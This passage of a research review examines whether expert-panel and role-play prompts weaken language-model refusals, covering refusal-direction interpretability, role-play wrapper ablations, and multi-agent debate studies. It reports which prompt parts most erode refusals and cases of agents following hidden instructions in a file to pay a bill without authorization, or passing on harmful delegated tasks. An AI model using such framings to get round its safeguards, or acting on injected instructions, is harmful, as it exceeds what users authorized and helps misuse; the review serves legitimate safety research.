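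This argument only partly applies to panel prompts. Hung and colleagues also observe that recent models often recognize a bare claim to be a researcher as a pretext, and a panel prompt likewise merely states that its speakers are experts. With a panel prompt, however, the model then writes the technical conversation itself, and nobody has shown whether its own fluent text makes it treat the request as more legitimate. If this explanation is right, a panel should weaken refusals more on subjects that real professionals discuss than on requests with no professional counterpart, such as writing a threat.

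### The refusal direction

All four explanations describe a model from the outside. Researchers can also examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token as it passes through the model's layers. A direction is a pattern of change in those numbers. If adding the pattern reliably changes the model's behavior in one way and removing it has the opposite effect, the direction helps cause that behavior.

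Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages,

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless,

gave a candidate direction for each layer and token position, from which they chose the most effective one. They could then strengthen it by adding r to the activations x, or erase it by subtracting the part of x that lies along r.

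Erasing the direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the exercises could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues also found that one kind of jailbreak, a computer-optimized string of characters, suppressed the same direction.

Later work has complicated this account. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals given because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. But adding the different directions to a model had much the same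 effect. A single refusal direction is therefore a useful simplification for experiments, but it leaves out some of the mechanism.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

A jailbreak could succeed because the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it does but answers anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for both causes in three open models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the special tokens that chat software adds after it to mark where the reply should start.

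At the end of the request, harmful instructions that the models answered still resembled harmful instructions that they refused. At the end of the special tokens, the answered ones resembled harmless instructions instead. The first position therefore mainly reflected harm, and the later one mainly reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

To check that the models represented harmfulness and refusal separately, Zhao and colleagues followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction pushed the models toward answering "yes", while strengthening the refusal direction still tended to produce a "no", as if it made refusal more likely without changing the models' assessment of harm. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal intact.

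When the researchers left out the special tokens, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3, and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. Refusal seems to arise partly at the start of the assistant's turn. In a panel, that start comes only once, before the first expert speaks, and the second and third experts' parts follow only a name or a label.

### The "safety relay" in role-play

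Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) used the same distinction to study role-play in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B on harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart with the same topic, form and requested output. The researchers presented both versions on their own and inside four role-play wrappers. All four wrappers were set in professional or scholarly situations, so the study is relevant to the explanation from professional work.

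Without the wrappers, refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4%, depending on the model and benchmark. With them, average refusal rates fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

Chowdhury and colleagues then measured how well the models' activations still separated harmful from harmless requests. Let r be the average difference between the two without a wrapper, and δ the same difference with one. Their score is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

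ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

The numerator measures how much of δ points along r, and the denominator scales the result. A score of 1 means the wrapper left the original difference at full strength, and a score near 0 means almost none of it remains along r. The researchers calculated the score over the tokens of the request and again over the tokens that introduce the reply.

For three models on AdvBench, in the later layers, the scores were as follows.

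| | At the request | At the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper removed the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Model still refused | not compared here | 0.26–0.30 |

When a wrapper succeeded, the models still distinguished the harmful request from its harmless counterpart while reading it, but much less of that distinction remained at the start of the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues call the presumed link between these two points the safety relay. The distinction at the start of the reply was also weak, though less so, when the model refused despite the wrapper, and a small difference in its strength may have determined whether the model refused.

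These results count against one version of the explanation from professional work, in which expert context makes a harmful request look harmless, because the models mostly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The results are compatible with another version, in which the model detects the harm but the context makes an answer seem appropriate. Hung and colleagues, using different prompts and measurements, report that specialist context moved requests into a region of the activations between clearly harmless and clearly harmful ones, so the disagreement isn't settled.

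The comparison also has a flaw. The Llama and Qwen models received a standard system prompt with the unwrapped requests but not with the wrapped ones, so the missing system prompt could account for part of the change. Gemma had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern, with scores of about 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply.

### Which part of the role-play does the work

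Chowdhury and colleagues also divided each wrapper into three parts: the persona, the scenario around the request, and a closing part with the task, rules and output instructions. They tested all eight combinations, including the request alone. This is the closest available test of the first two explanations because it separates the instructions from the persona.

On average, the persona increased the share of harmful answers the least. Adding one to a prompt that already had a scenario and closing instructions raised the share by 12.4 percentage points. Without a persona, adding the closing instructions to a scenario raised it by 53.7 points, and adding a scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4 points. These averages cover four models, two benchmarks and four wrappers.

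This suggests that the main cause is competing instructions rather than the character, at least for these wrappers. Attribution to a character could still play a part, because a scenario can also suggest that the words belong to someone else. The effects also depended on the surrounding parts of the prompt, so three experts would not necessarily have triple the 12.4-point effect measured for personas.

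The researchers tested whether activations at the start of the reply influence refusal by editing them without changing the prompt. Restoring the missing difference between harmful and harmless requests brought refusals back to 100% in the best settings. Removing the difference from unwrapped requests cut refusals to as low as 3.2%. The researchers built and tested these edits on the same requests, so the figures are exploratory.

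The persona again mattered less than the rest of the wrapper in a stricter test on held-out requests. The researchers tried to undo the average effect that adding one part of the wrapper had inside the model. In prompts without a persona, undoing the effect of the scenario or the closing instructions reduced harmful answers in all four models, by 10.9 to 71.7 points. Undoing the effect of a persona reduced them by 16.1 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, and made almost no difference in the two Qwen models.

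However, the edits were crude. Undoing the scenario's effect also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points for Llama and 87.4 for Gemma. Making a model refuse almost everything shows that these activations influence refusal, but it doesn't isolate a mechanism for judging harm.

In Llama, the researchers traced part of the scenario's effect to three attention heads, small components that carry information between token positions. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points. The researchers then tested whether these heads respond to the difference between acting out an activity and analyzing it. This matters for panels because their experts mostly analyze. But rewording the same instruction also changed the result, so the question remains open.

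### Refusal and persona as separate directions

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, looked more directly at what a character adds. Much of their work concerns Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model that has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running internal state. Besides the refusal direction, they calculated a persona direction, which is the change in activations when a harmful request is wrapped in DAN-style role-play.

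They then strengthened refusal, suppressed the persona, or did both while the model wrote its reply.

| Change to Falcon-Mamba | Attack success rate for role-play |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Refusal amplified | 38.0% |
| Persona suppressed | 79.5% |
| Refusal amplified and persona suppressed | 17.5% |

Suppressing the persona had almost no effect by itself, so the persona was not simply masking a refusal that would otherwise have appeared. But suppressing it made a clear difference once the researchers had amplified refusal, which suggests that the persona mainly undermines a refusal after it has started.

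The text of the replies supports that reading. Bosco and Srinivasan examined 200 replies from a related version of the method that amplified refusal in several layers. Of these, 169 opened with a disclaimer typical of refusals, compared with 13 without amplification. In 28 cases, the reply clearly drifted from the disclaimer back into a harmful answer. They attribute this to the persona in the prompt, which remains in the context while the model writes. Amplifying refusal worked better against attacks that set up no persona. It reduced the attack success rate from 98.0% to 5.0% for a dictated opening and from 87.0% to 16.5% for a fictional frame, but only to 30.0% for role-play.

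Under the formula, the first few words of a refusal can make the rest more likely. But the instructions and the persona are also in the context, and when replies drifted, these sometimes had the stronger effect. In a panel, a cautious remark by the first expert might likewise be followed by the requested content.

The result is weaker in other models. On Mistral-7B, which does use attention, amplifying refusal and suppressing the persona reduced role-play success from 86.0% to 51.0%. In a separate test on Mistral, amplifying refusal alone raised success from 63.5% to 78.0%. Against a stronger persona attack on the same model, amplifying refusal alone reduced success from 97.0% to 77.0%, and the two changes together reduced it to 5.0%, in a single run. The benefit of combining them did not carry over to two other models, RWKV-6 and Zamba2.

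The relation between the persona direction and the refusal direction also varies. Bosco and Srinivasan measured it with the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The cosine was −0.30 in Falcon-Mamba, where the persona pushed somewhat against refusal. In Mistral it was +0.74 in the main stream of activations and −0.11 at the output of the attention components. How playing a character relates to refusal therefore depends on the model and on where in the model it is measured, so a general claim that it turns refusal off would be too simple.

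### Characters and steps as features of a prompt

In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined 100 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful questions and tried the resulting prompts on seven models released between August 2023 and October 2024, making 35,000 attempts in total. They labelled each prompt for 37 features and used a machine-learning method to estimate which features directly caused which kinds of response.

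Two of the features resemble parts of a panel prompt. "Positive Character" means the prompt gives a persona idealized good qualities, and "Number of Task Steps" counts the separate procedures the prompt asks for. Pan and colleagues list both among the main direct causes of harmful answers.

Positive Character is also among the main direct causes of refusals, so a good character can apparently push the response either way. The number of steps appears in the lists for harmful answers, warnings, constructive guidance and neutral replies, but not in the list for refusals. Each list shows only five features, so the number of steps may still affect refusals.

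Pan and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite failed prompts so that they contained more of the suspected causes. On their own data, success rose from 23.66% to 28.01% for a Qwen model and from 14.34% to 15.07% for Llama 3. Padding the prompts to a similar length produced smaller gains or none, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. But the gain for Llama 3 is very small, and the rewriting could change several features, so the test doesn't isolate the number of steps.

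The study's design also doesn't fully support the word "causal". It used only 100 templates, and features such as a character's qualities probably varied mainly from template to template, so the 35,000 attempts provide far fewer than 35,000 independent comparisons. The method also assumed from the start which features could influence which others. None of the 37 features measures how many voices a prompt contains or whether they talk to each other. A panel in which three experts each contribute a step would score higher on steps, but the study can't separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the experts.

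### What is still untested for several voices

None of these experiments compares one expert with three while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. On competing instructions, the role-play studies provide good evidence that rules and output instructions matter, but not that a rule about reaching agreement matters. Such a rule might matter a lot, because a single expert who declines would block the conclusion the prompt asks for, or it might matter little, because the experts can agree to decline.

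The idea that attributing an answer to a character weakens a refusal has weaker support even for one character, and there is no evidence on whether dividing the answer among several characters increases the effect. There is also no evidence on whether a professional context has more effect when it includes several experts. A discussion among specialists may look more authentic than a single self-described expert, or the model may treat both as equally unconvincing pretexts.

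Self-conditioning, the effect of the model's own earlier text on what it writes next, is the explanation that depends most on having several voices, but it has not been tested with them. Chowdhury and colleagues measured activations before the reply began, so their results cover at most the moment before the first expert speaks. Researchers studying panels would need to repeat the measurement each time the speaker changes. They could also fix the first expert's lines, using a refusal in one condition and a neutral remark in another, and compare how often the later experts decline. This comparison requires control over the beginning of the model's reply but no access to the model's internals.

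This evidence is also limited because most of it comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Chowdhury and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off. A reasoning model can consider the request at length before writing the first expert's lines, which might strengthen the refusal or give the model more room to plan the scene.

### A critical voice could restore the refusal

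The same mechanisms could make a panel safer than a single character. The format includes critics, and one may object to the request itself. That objection then becomes part of the context for every later speaker. In the invented example above, a first refusal spreads to the whole panel 81% of the time.

The experiments inside models make it plausible that a critic in the dialogue could bring back a refusal. Role-play left much of the models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests intact, so a critic's lines could still draw on it. Small changes to the activations at the start of the reply were enough to restore refusals, but a researcher made those changes directly, and a sentence in the dialogue might not have the same effect. The finding that positive characters can cause refusals is also consistent with this, since a conscientious expert is such a character.

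Whether the refusal weakens would depend largely on what the critic objects to. Ordinary panel prompts ask for criticism without saying which kind, and a request for better reasoning encourages the critic to correct individual steps more than to object to answering at all.

The objection may also come too late. If the critic speaks last, the earlier experts may already have given the forbidden content, and a final refusal can't remove it from the reply. In multi-agent debate, an operator can still withhold the earlier messages, so measurements of critics in that setting don't directly show what a critic does inside a single reply.

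## Does debate make harmful answers more or less likely?

Debate could stop a harmful answer, because one agent may object to what another has written. It could also spread one, because the agents read each other's messages before writing their own. Three studies of multi-agent debate have tested this, and their results disagree. In the first, debate made some models less toxic and others more toxic. In the second, four debate systems each produced more harmful answers than a single model. In the third, debate slightly reduced successful jailbreaks, but the reduction comes from only one or two cases.

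In all three studies, the debaters are separate calls to a model. Only the second includes results for a setup close to a panel inside one prompt.

### Debating with a safer or a more harmful partner

Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, had two agents discuss each of 100 harmful requests from a collection of human attempts to make Anthropic's models misbehave. Each agent first answered alone. In each of two further rounds, it received the other agent's latest answer as advice and wrote a new one.

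The researchers used prompts to give the agents different intentions. Harmless agents received explicit safety instructions, neutral agents received only the request, and harmful agents received a prompt that made harmful output more likely. The models, which are now old, included Llama-2-7b-chat, an "uncensored" version of it that had lost much of its safety training, and text-davinci-003 from the GPT-3 family.

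A classifier gave each answer a toxicity score, the probability that the text was offensive. The agents had no judge and gave no joint answer, so each had its own score.

| Agent | Partner | First answer | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored Llama, harmful | Llama chat, harmless | 0.620 | 0.426 |
| Llama chat, harmless | Uncensored Llama, harmful | 0.279 | 0.358 |
| Uncensored Llama, harmful | Another copy, also harmful | 0.619 | 0.519 and 0.532 (the two copies) |
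| Uncensored Llama, harmful | None, revises its own answer | 0.621 | 0.527 |
| text-davinci-003, neutral | text-davinci-003, harmful | 0.198 | 0.671 |
| text-davinci-003, harmful | text-davinci-003, neutral | 0.672 | 0.826 |

The harmful Llama agent became much less toxic when it debated a harmless one, while its partner became somewhat more toxic. The pair's average toxicity fell from 0.45 to 0.39. Both text-davinci-003 agents became more toxic, and their average rose from 0.44 to 0.75.

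Two harmful Llama agents ended up at about the same level as one that revised its own answer, so exchanging messages added nothing to what a second and third attempt would have achieved. The larger drop, to 0.426, occurred only when an agent had a safer partner.

The neutral text-davinci-003 agent may have done so badly because it had neither safety instructions nor the safety training of later chat models. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had more of that training and was told to be harmless, went from 0.199 to 0.171 in a debate, apparently with a harmful agent running a smaller GPT-3 model. But because the models and instructions both changed, we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more.

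In another test, Chern and colleagues paired an agent with a partner whose answer never changed and let the agent revise its own answer five times. Harmful agents moved more toward harmless partners than harmless agents moved toward harmful ones, mostly in the first two rounds.

The toxicity scores are a rough measure of harm. The classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.75 on labelled conversations. It also looked for offensive language, so it could miss polite instructions for a crime. In one published example, an agent that had agreed to help with a crime read its partner's refusal, then agreed again but added a warning about the consequences.

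### Four debate systems against a single model

An outside user can't usually give one of the debaters a harmful system prompt. Qi, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Amplified Vulnerabilities*, therefore studied a user who can only send a request to a debate system. They tested four systems that other researchers had designed to improve answers:

- In Multi-Persona, one agent supports an answer, another attacks it, and a judge either decides or asks for another round.
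- In Exchange of Thoughts, two agents work on the problem and comment on each other's solutions, and a third combines them.
- In ChatEval, a member of the public, a critic and a scientist speak in turn and later score the answers.
- In AgentVerse, the system picks experts for the question. One agent drafts an answer, critics revise it, and an evaluator selects or combines their versions.

The researchers ran each system with GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-V3. They used explicitly harmful instructions from HarmBench and prompts from Do Not Answer, which also contains milder requests, such as one for a dirty joke. The baseline was a single call to the same model with a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant.

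GPT-4o graded the responses from 1, for declining or redirecting the request, to 5, for fulfilling it completely. Let h(r) be the grade of a message r, and let rᵢ(t) be the message that agent i writes in round t. The study reports three measures:

- The worst-message score is the highest grade in the whole debate, max h(rᵢ(t)) over all agents and rounds.
- The final-answer score is the grade of the answer that the system gives at the end.
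- The diffusion rate is the probability that the final answer scores at least 3, given that at least one message in the debate did.

A grade of 3 means the response engages with the request without the necessary precautions but isn't glaringly inappropriate. The table gives averages over all four models and both sets of requests, before any attempt to disguise the requests.

| System | Worst message | Final answer | Diffusion rate |
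|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.22 | 1.22 (the same message) | – |
| Multi-Persona | 3.43 | 2.20 | 49% |
| Exchange of Thoughts | 2.66 | 1.59 | 35% |
| ChatEval | 2.44 | 1.61 | 36% |
| AgentVerse | 3.40 | 2.62 | 65% |

From these figures, Qi and colleagues conclude that debate is inherently more fragile than a single model. They suggest that the roles weaken each agent's safety training and that the interaction then amplifies the harm. The diffusion rates also show that the system filters out some of that harm. In Exchange of Thoughts, about two thirds of the debates that contained a harmful message still ended with an answer that scored below 3.

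### The worst of nine messages

The first column of the table compares the worst message in a debate with a single reply from a lone model. A debate with three agents and three rounds has nine messages. Even if each is no more dangerous than the lone model's reply, the worst of the nine will usually be more dangerous than that reply.

If each message has an independent probability p of being harmful, the probability that at least one of k messages is harmful is

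1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each message independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, a debate of nine messages has a 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%, chance of containing at least one harmful message. The debate would therefore produce something harmful far more often than a single model writing one message, even though debating had no effect on any message.

The same effect appears in average scores. Suppose a harmful message scores 4 and any other message scores 1. A single message then averages 1.3, while the most harmful of nine messages averages about 2.8. These numbers are invented, but the gap between them is about as large as some of those in the table.

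Real messages aren't independent, because they all respond to the same request and later ones also respond to earlier ones. If a model refuses some requests every time and answers others every time, the worst of nine messages will be no worse than the first. Many debates also stop early, and AgentVerse tends to finish after one round. With only three messages, the probability in the example would be 27%. The arithmetic therefore shows that the gap would exist even if debate had no effect, but not how much of the measured gap comes from counting more messages. A fairer baseline would sample the single model once for each message in the debate and take the worst reply.

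Qi and colleagues report that the worst harm score per round usually rises as a debate goes on, but their figures for the second and third rounds include only the debates that lasted that long. In one published example, three agents all refused, and the system stopped after the first round because they agreed. The later averages leave out debates like this, so they could rise even if no agent became more willing to help.

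Evidence from longer conversations with a single model suggests the opposite. *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a study of role-play over many turns, found that models with an assigned persona initially followed harmful requests more often than models without one. As the conversations continued, the models with personas refused more unsafe requests and behaved more like the models without them. These models weren't debating, but the result weakens the assumption that a persona's effect on refusals grows with time.

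### Instructions that discourage refusal

Comparing final answers is fairer, because each system produces one. The debate systems' final answers were still more harmful than the single model's replies, by 0.4 to 1.4 points on average.

Part of that difference may come from the agents' standing instructions. The single model had only the usual assistant prompt. In Multi-Persona, the judge was told never to refuse and always to give a reasoned answer, and the supporting agent was told to treat sensitive topics as fiction or ethical reflection. The instructions also included a request for safe answers, but a judge that may not refuse is at a disadvantage when refusal is the right response. Yu and colleagues found that a ban on refusing also mattered in a DAN-style prompt.

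The other three systems all ask for a definite answer, though none bans refusal outright. AgentVerse tells its critics to find flaws and propose an improved version, and its evaluator then looks for the more relevant, accurate, complete and clear answer. A refusal is a poor answer by those standards. AgentVerse also had the most harmful final answers.

The results for GPT-4o fit this explanation. On the HarmBench requests, the model on its own scored 1.00, which means that it declined every time. Its final answers after debate stayed close to complete refusal in Exchange of Thoughts, ChatEval and AgentVerse, averaging 1.15, 1.10 and 1.31. They averaged 1.73 in Multi-Persona, the only one of the four debates that bans refusing.

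The spread was much larger with DeepSeek-V3. Harmfulness scores for its final answers to the same requests ranged from 1.29 in ChatEval to 3.38 in AgentVerse, compared with 1.07 for the single model. Debate therefore coincided with more harmful answers, but the role instructions could also have contributed. Researchers would have to give the single model the same instructions, or give the debaters none, to find out whether the debate itself caused the increase.

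### A benchmark with almost no successful jailbreaks

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, asked directly whether debate dampens or strengthens an attack. Their measure is the amplification factor,

AF = (success rate against the debate system) / (success rate against a single agent)

A factor below 1 means that debate dampens the attack, and a factor above 1 means that it makes the attack more effective.

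The debate system has five equal agents and an orchestrator. The orchestrator sends out the task description, and each agent proposes an answer with its reasons and evidence. The agents then read each other's proposals and revise their own once. Finally, the orchestrator reads the revised proposals and writes the system's answer. All of them ran on GPT-4o in the main experiments.

For 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, with an attack added to the prompt, the success rate against the debate system was 2.38%. The amplification factor, which is this rate divided by the single agent's, was 0.88, so the single agent's rate was about 2.70%. Debate therefore appeared to lower the success rate by only about 0.3 percentage points.

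These percentages are too small to support a comparison. If they are simple fractions of at most 100 requests, 2.38% can only be 1 out of 42 or 2 out of 84, and 2.70% can only be 1 out of 37 or 2 out of 74, so each side had only one or two successful jailbreaks. The totals might be below 100 because the benchmark's general definition of success leaves out tasks that a system already gets wrong without an attack.

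If the counts were 1 out of 42 and 1 out of 37, one more success against the debate system would have changed the factor from 0.88 to about 1.8. The 95% confidence interval for 1 out of 42 is about 0.1% to 12.6%. Liu and colleagues describe two other factors in their results as noise because each is based on at most two tasks per side, and by that standard the 0.88 is noise too. In the experiment, this attack almost always failed against GPT-4o, with or without a debate.

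The rest of the benchmark has larger numbers, though it concerns wrong answers and unauthorized actions.

| Attack | Outcome | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| False documents in the agents' search results | Wrong final answer | 0.74 |
| Text added to the description of a tool | Wrong final answer | 0.87 |
| Instructions hidden in a file or email | File access or action that the task doesn't permit | 1.22–3.00 |

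Two published cases show how the same system can have opposite effects. In one, three of the five agents found documents that named the wrong winner of a Nobel Prize. No agent changed its mind during the debate, but the orchestrator compared the evidence and chose the other two agents' answer. A single agent that found the same documents answered incorrectly.

In the other case, the user asked only for an address update. Text hidden in the address file told the agents to open another file, which contained an ordinary bill. A single agent opened the bill but changed only the address. In the debate, two of five agents recommended paying the bill at first. After one exchange all five did, and the orchestrator sent the money.

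In the first case, the orchestrator provided the protection because it could check the claims. In the second, no evidence contradicted the bill, so the suggestion to pay it met no factual objection. A harmful request is in some ways more like the second case. Instructions for a crime can be accurate, and an orchestrator that looks only for errors would have no reason to reject them.

*MADBench* also tests newer models, but not on jailbreaks. When three of five agents deliberately pushed the same wrong answer, they turned a correct final answer into a wrong one in 28.3% of cases with GPT-4o, 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. The newer models resisted misleading agents better, but this is weak evidence about whether a debate among them would answer a harmful request.

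### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When *Amplified Vulnerabilities* and *MADBench* tested GPT-4o on explicitly harmful requests, the single model and most of the debate systems almost always refused. The large increases that *Amplified Vulnerabilities* reports come mainly from other measures, other models, milder requests, and a system that told its judge not to refuse.

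Much of the remaining disagreement comes from which messages are scored. In one published Multi-Persona debate, both debaters gave harmful answers, and then the judge decided that nobody should carry out the request. That debate is a serious failure under a worst-message score but can count as a refusal under a final-answer score. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) used a third measure, the share of all messages that were unsafe, and reported that debate alone reduced it by up to 17.7% on HarmBench. Two refusals partly offset one harmful message on that measure but don't affect a worst-message score.

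The two approaches suit different situations. The final-answer score is the relevant one if users see only the final answer. Qi and colleagues intended the worst-message score for when the user can read everything the agents write.

Roles also matter. The equal agents in *MADBench* had no character to play and no instruction to keep arguing, while Chern and colleagues deliberately made some agents harmful. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), one agent made unsafe requests of another, which complied more often when it had the lower status. A panel in which a senior expert directs a junior one might therefore behave differently from a panel of equals.

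*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction of the effect can also depend on the model. The study gave 49 harmful tasks to six newer models, first as single agents and then in pairs. In each pair, a principal received the task and could pass all or part of it to a subordinate, which saw only the principal's instruction. The agents delegated work but didn't criticize each other or vote.

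| Model | Tasks fully completed by a single agent | Instructions fully carried out under delegation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% |

The changes for Gemini and Kimi are two tasks each, so they could easily be due to chance. The other changes are larger and go in both directions. As a principal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused most tasks outright and rarely passed on a harmful instruction, so the extra agent gave it another opportunity to stop the request. DeepSeek-V3.2 usually passed the request on with its harmful purpose intact.

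The second column probably overstates the harm for some models, because it counts every instruction that the subordinate carried out in full, including those from which the principal had removed the harmful part. GPT-5's principal passed on a harmful instruction in only one of the 49 tasks, yet its subordinate fully carried out 18 instructions. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that the principal often failed to remove all the harm, but some of those instructions may have been safe. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the increase is real even if all the instructions with the harmful part removed were safe. At least 26 of its 38 fully executed instructions must have come from delegations that kept the harmful intent, compared with 15 tasks that it completed alone.

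Unlike the single agents, the principals also worked under pressure to perform, such as a deadline. As in *Amplified Vulnerabilities*, both the number of agents and their instructions changed.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), teams of cooperative agents behaved differently on safety matters from the same model working alone. Having the agents review each other's work, or giving them a group chat for coordination, did not reliably restore the single agent's behavior.

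Together, these results suggest that the effect of debate depends on the agents and their instructions. Debate tends to make harmful answers less likely when at least one agent is reliably safe and has the authority to stop the answer. Instructions that reward completeness and discourage refusal tend to have the opposite effect, especially with a model whose own refusals are weak. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is an inference from the pattern of results.

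### What this means for one model writing every voice

*Amplified Vulnerabilities* rewrote harmful requests to exploit the debate format, which made the output of all four debate systems more harmful. It also gave rewritten requests to a single model as a baseline, and that model's average score rose from 1.22 to 2.60. This baseline result is the most relevant one for a panel in a single prompt.

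The study doesn't specify which rewritten prompt the single model received in that baseline. It gives five versions, one general and one for each debate system, and all five set up a scene in which three voices discuss the request. If the single model received any of them, it was responding to something close to a multi-persona debate prompt, though the wording was designed for debate systems and doesn't resemble an ordinary panel of experts. In one published transcript of a Multi-Persona debate, the first agent took such a prompt literally and wrote lines for all three characters in its own message before the other two agents had said anything.

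With the rewriting, the average worst-message score rose by about 28% for AgentVerse, from 3.40 to 4.35, and by about 80% for ChatEval, from 2.44 to 4.39. These are the smallest and largest relative increases in the body of the paper. The abstract's wording, that average harmfulness increased "from 28.14% to 80.34%", reads like a nearly threefold rise in one quantity.

The single model's score rose by 113%, a larger relative increase than any debate system's, partly because it started so low. It rose by 1.38 points, within the range of 0.84 to 1.53 for the debate systems' final answers. So the rewriting had a large effect even without several real agents. After the rewriting, the single model averaged 2.60, while final answers averaged 2.78 for Exchange of Thoughts and 3.73 for Multi-Persona.

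The single-model averages hide large differences between models and between the two sets of requests.

| Model | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten | Do Not Answer, original | Do Not Answer, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 3.46 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 2.57 | 1.46 | 3.37 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.07 | 3.45 | 1.58 | 3.69 |

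GPT-4o still declined most of the explicitly harmful requests, and most of its increase came from the set that includes milder ones. DeepSeek-V3 changed a lot on both sets. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the four models, barely changed on the HarmBench requests. It had also resisted many older role-play prompts in tests by Shen and colleagues.

The same GPT-3.5-turbo gave final answers with an average score of 4.58 when the rewritten HarmBench requests went through Multi-Persona, a system with several agents and its own role instructions. A prompt that described several voices was almost harmless with this model. A high score for a debate system is therefore poor evidence that the same model would write a harmful panel in one reply.

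These results can't show that the voices caused the increase. The rewriting also added a fictional setting, pressure for detail and elaborate language, all of which might weaken a refusal without extra characters. No version had the same setting with only one voice. The grader also read the rewritten request alongside each response, and the request's framing may have influenced the grades.

When a single prompt produces the whole panel, the worst-message score is the better measure because the user reads every line. But the arithmetic for nine independent messages doesn't apply, because the experts' lines depend on one another and a model that refuses at the start of its reply usually writes no panel.

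A single reply also lacks the safeguard that worked best in *MADBench*, an orchestrator that could reject the agents' text before the user saw an answer.

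## How much does a panel of personas achieve against a single model?

There is little direct evidence. The closest measurement is the single-model baseline that Qi and colleagues ran with rewritten requests. It used older models and changed more than the number of participants, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary panel of experts would get from a current model.

Larger collections of jailbreaks leave the same gap. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduced HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 model responses that people have labelled for harm. It covers 100 harmful goals and 11 model configurations, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. It includes the plain request and 11 attacks, none of which is an expert panel. Success rates range from 4.9% for the plain request to 58.8% for a multi-turn attack, so an average for "jailbreaks" would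 predict very little about expert panels. The 19.4% for Tree of Attacks with Pruning isn't a figure for panels either, although the name resembles "Tree-of-Thoughts".

There is better evidence on a related question, which is whether the answers a jailbreak produces are any good.

### Compliance and usefulness

Most attack success rates measure compliance. In *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (2025), for example, a judge model grades the target model's cooperation with an unsafe task from 1 to 5. A detailed, compliant answer gets a high grade, and the judge isn't instructed to check whether the details are correct.

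A person who wants to misuse the answer needs both compliance and accuracy:

P(useful answer) = P(model complies) × P(answer is useful | model complies)

Suppose that someone sends a model 100 harmful requests, first directly and then inside a panel prompt. These numbers are invented:

| | Asked directly | Panel prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model complies | 10 | 40 |
| Useful share of those answers | 80% | 30% |
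| Useful answers | 8 | 12 |
| Compliant but useless answers | 2 | 28 |

The panel quadrupled the attack success rate, from 10% to 40%, while the number of useful answers rose by half, from 8 to 12. If only 20% of the successful attacks had given useful answers, the panel would have produced as many useful answers as asking directly, and below 20% it would have produced fewer.

The panel's 28 useless answers also matter, because 70% of its output is wrong or empty and someone without expertise can't easily tell those answers from the 12 useful ones. But the panel's 12 useful answers and the single model's 8 may not be equally serious. A model that answers 10% of harmful requests directly probably answers the mildest ones, so the panel's extra answers could include worse material. A count of useful answers needs to be broken down by severity before it can be used to measure risk.

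### The jailbreak tax

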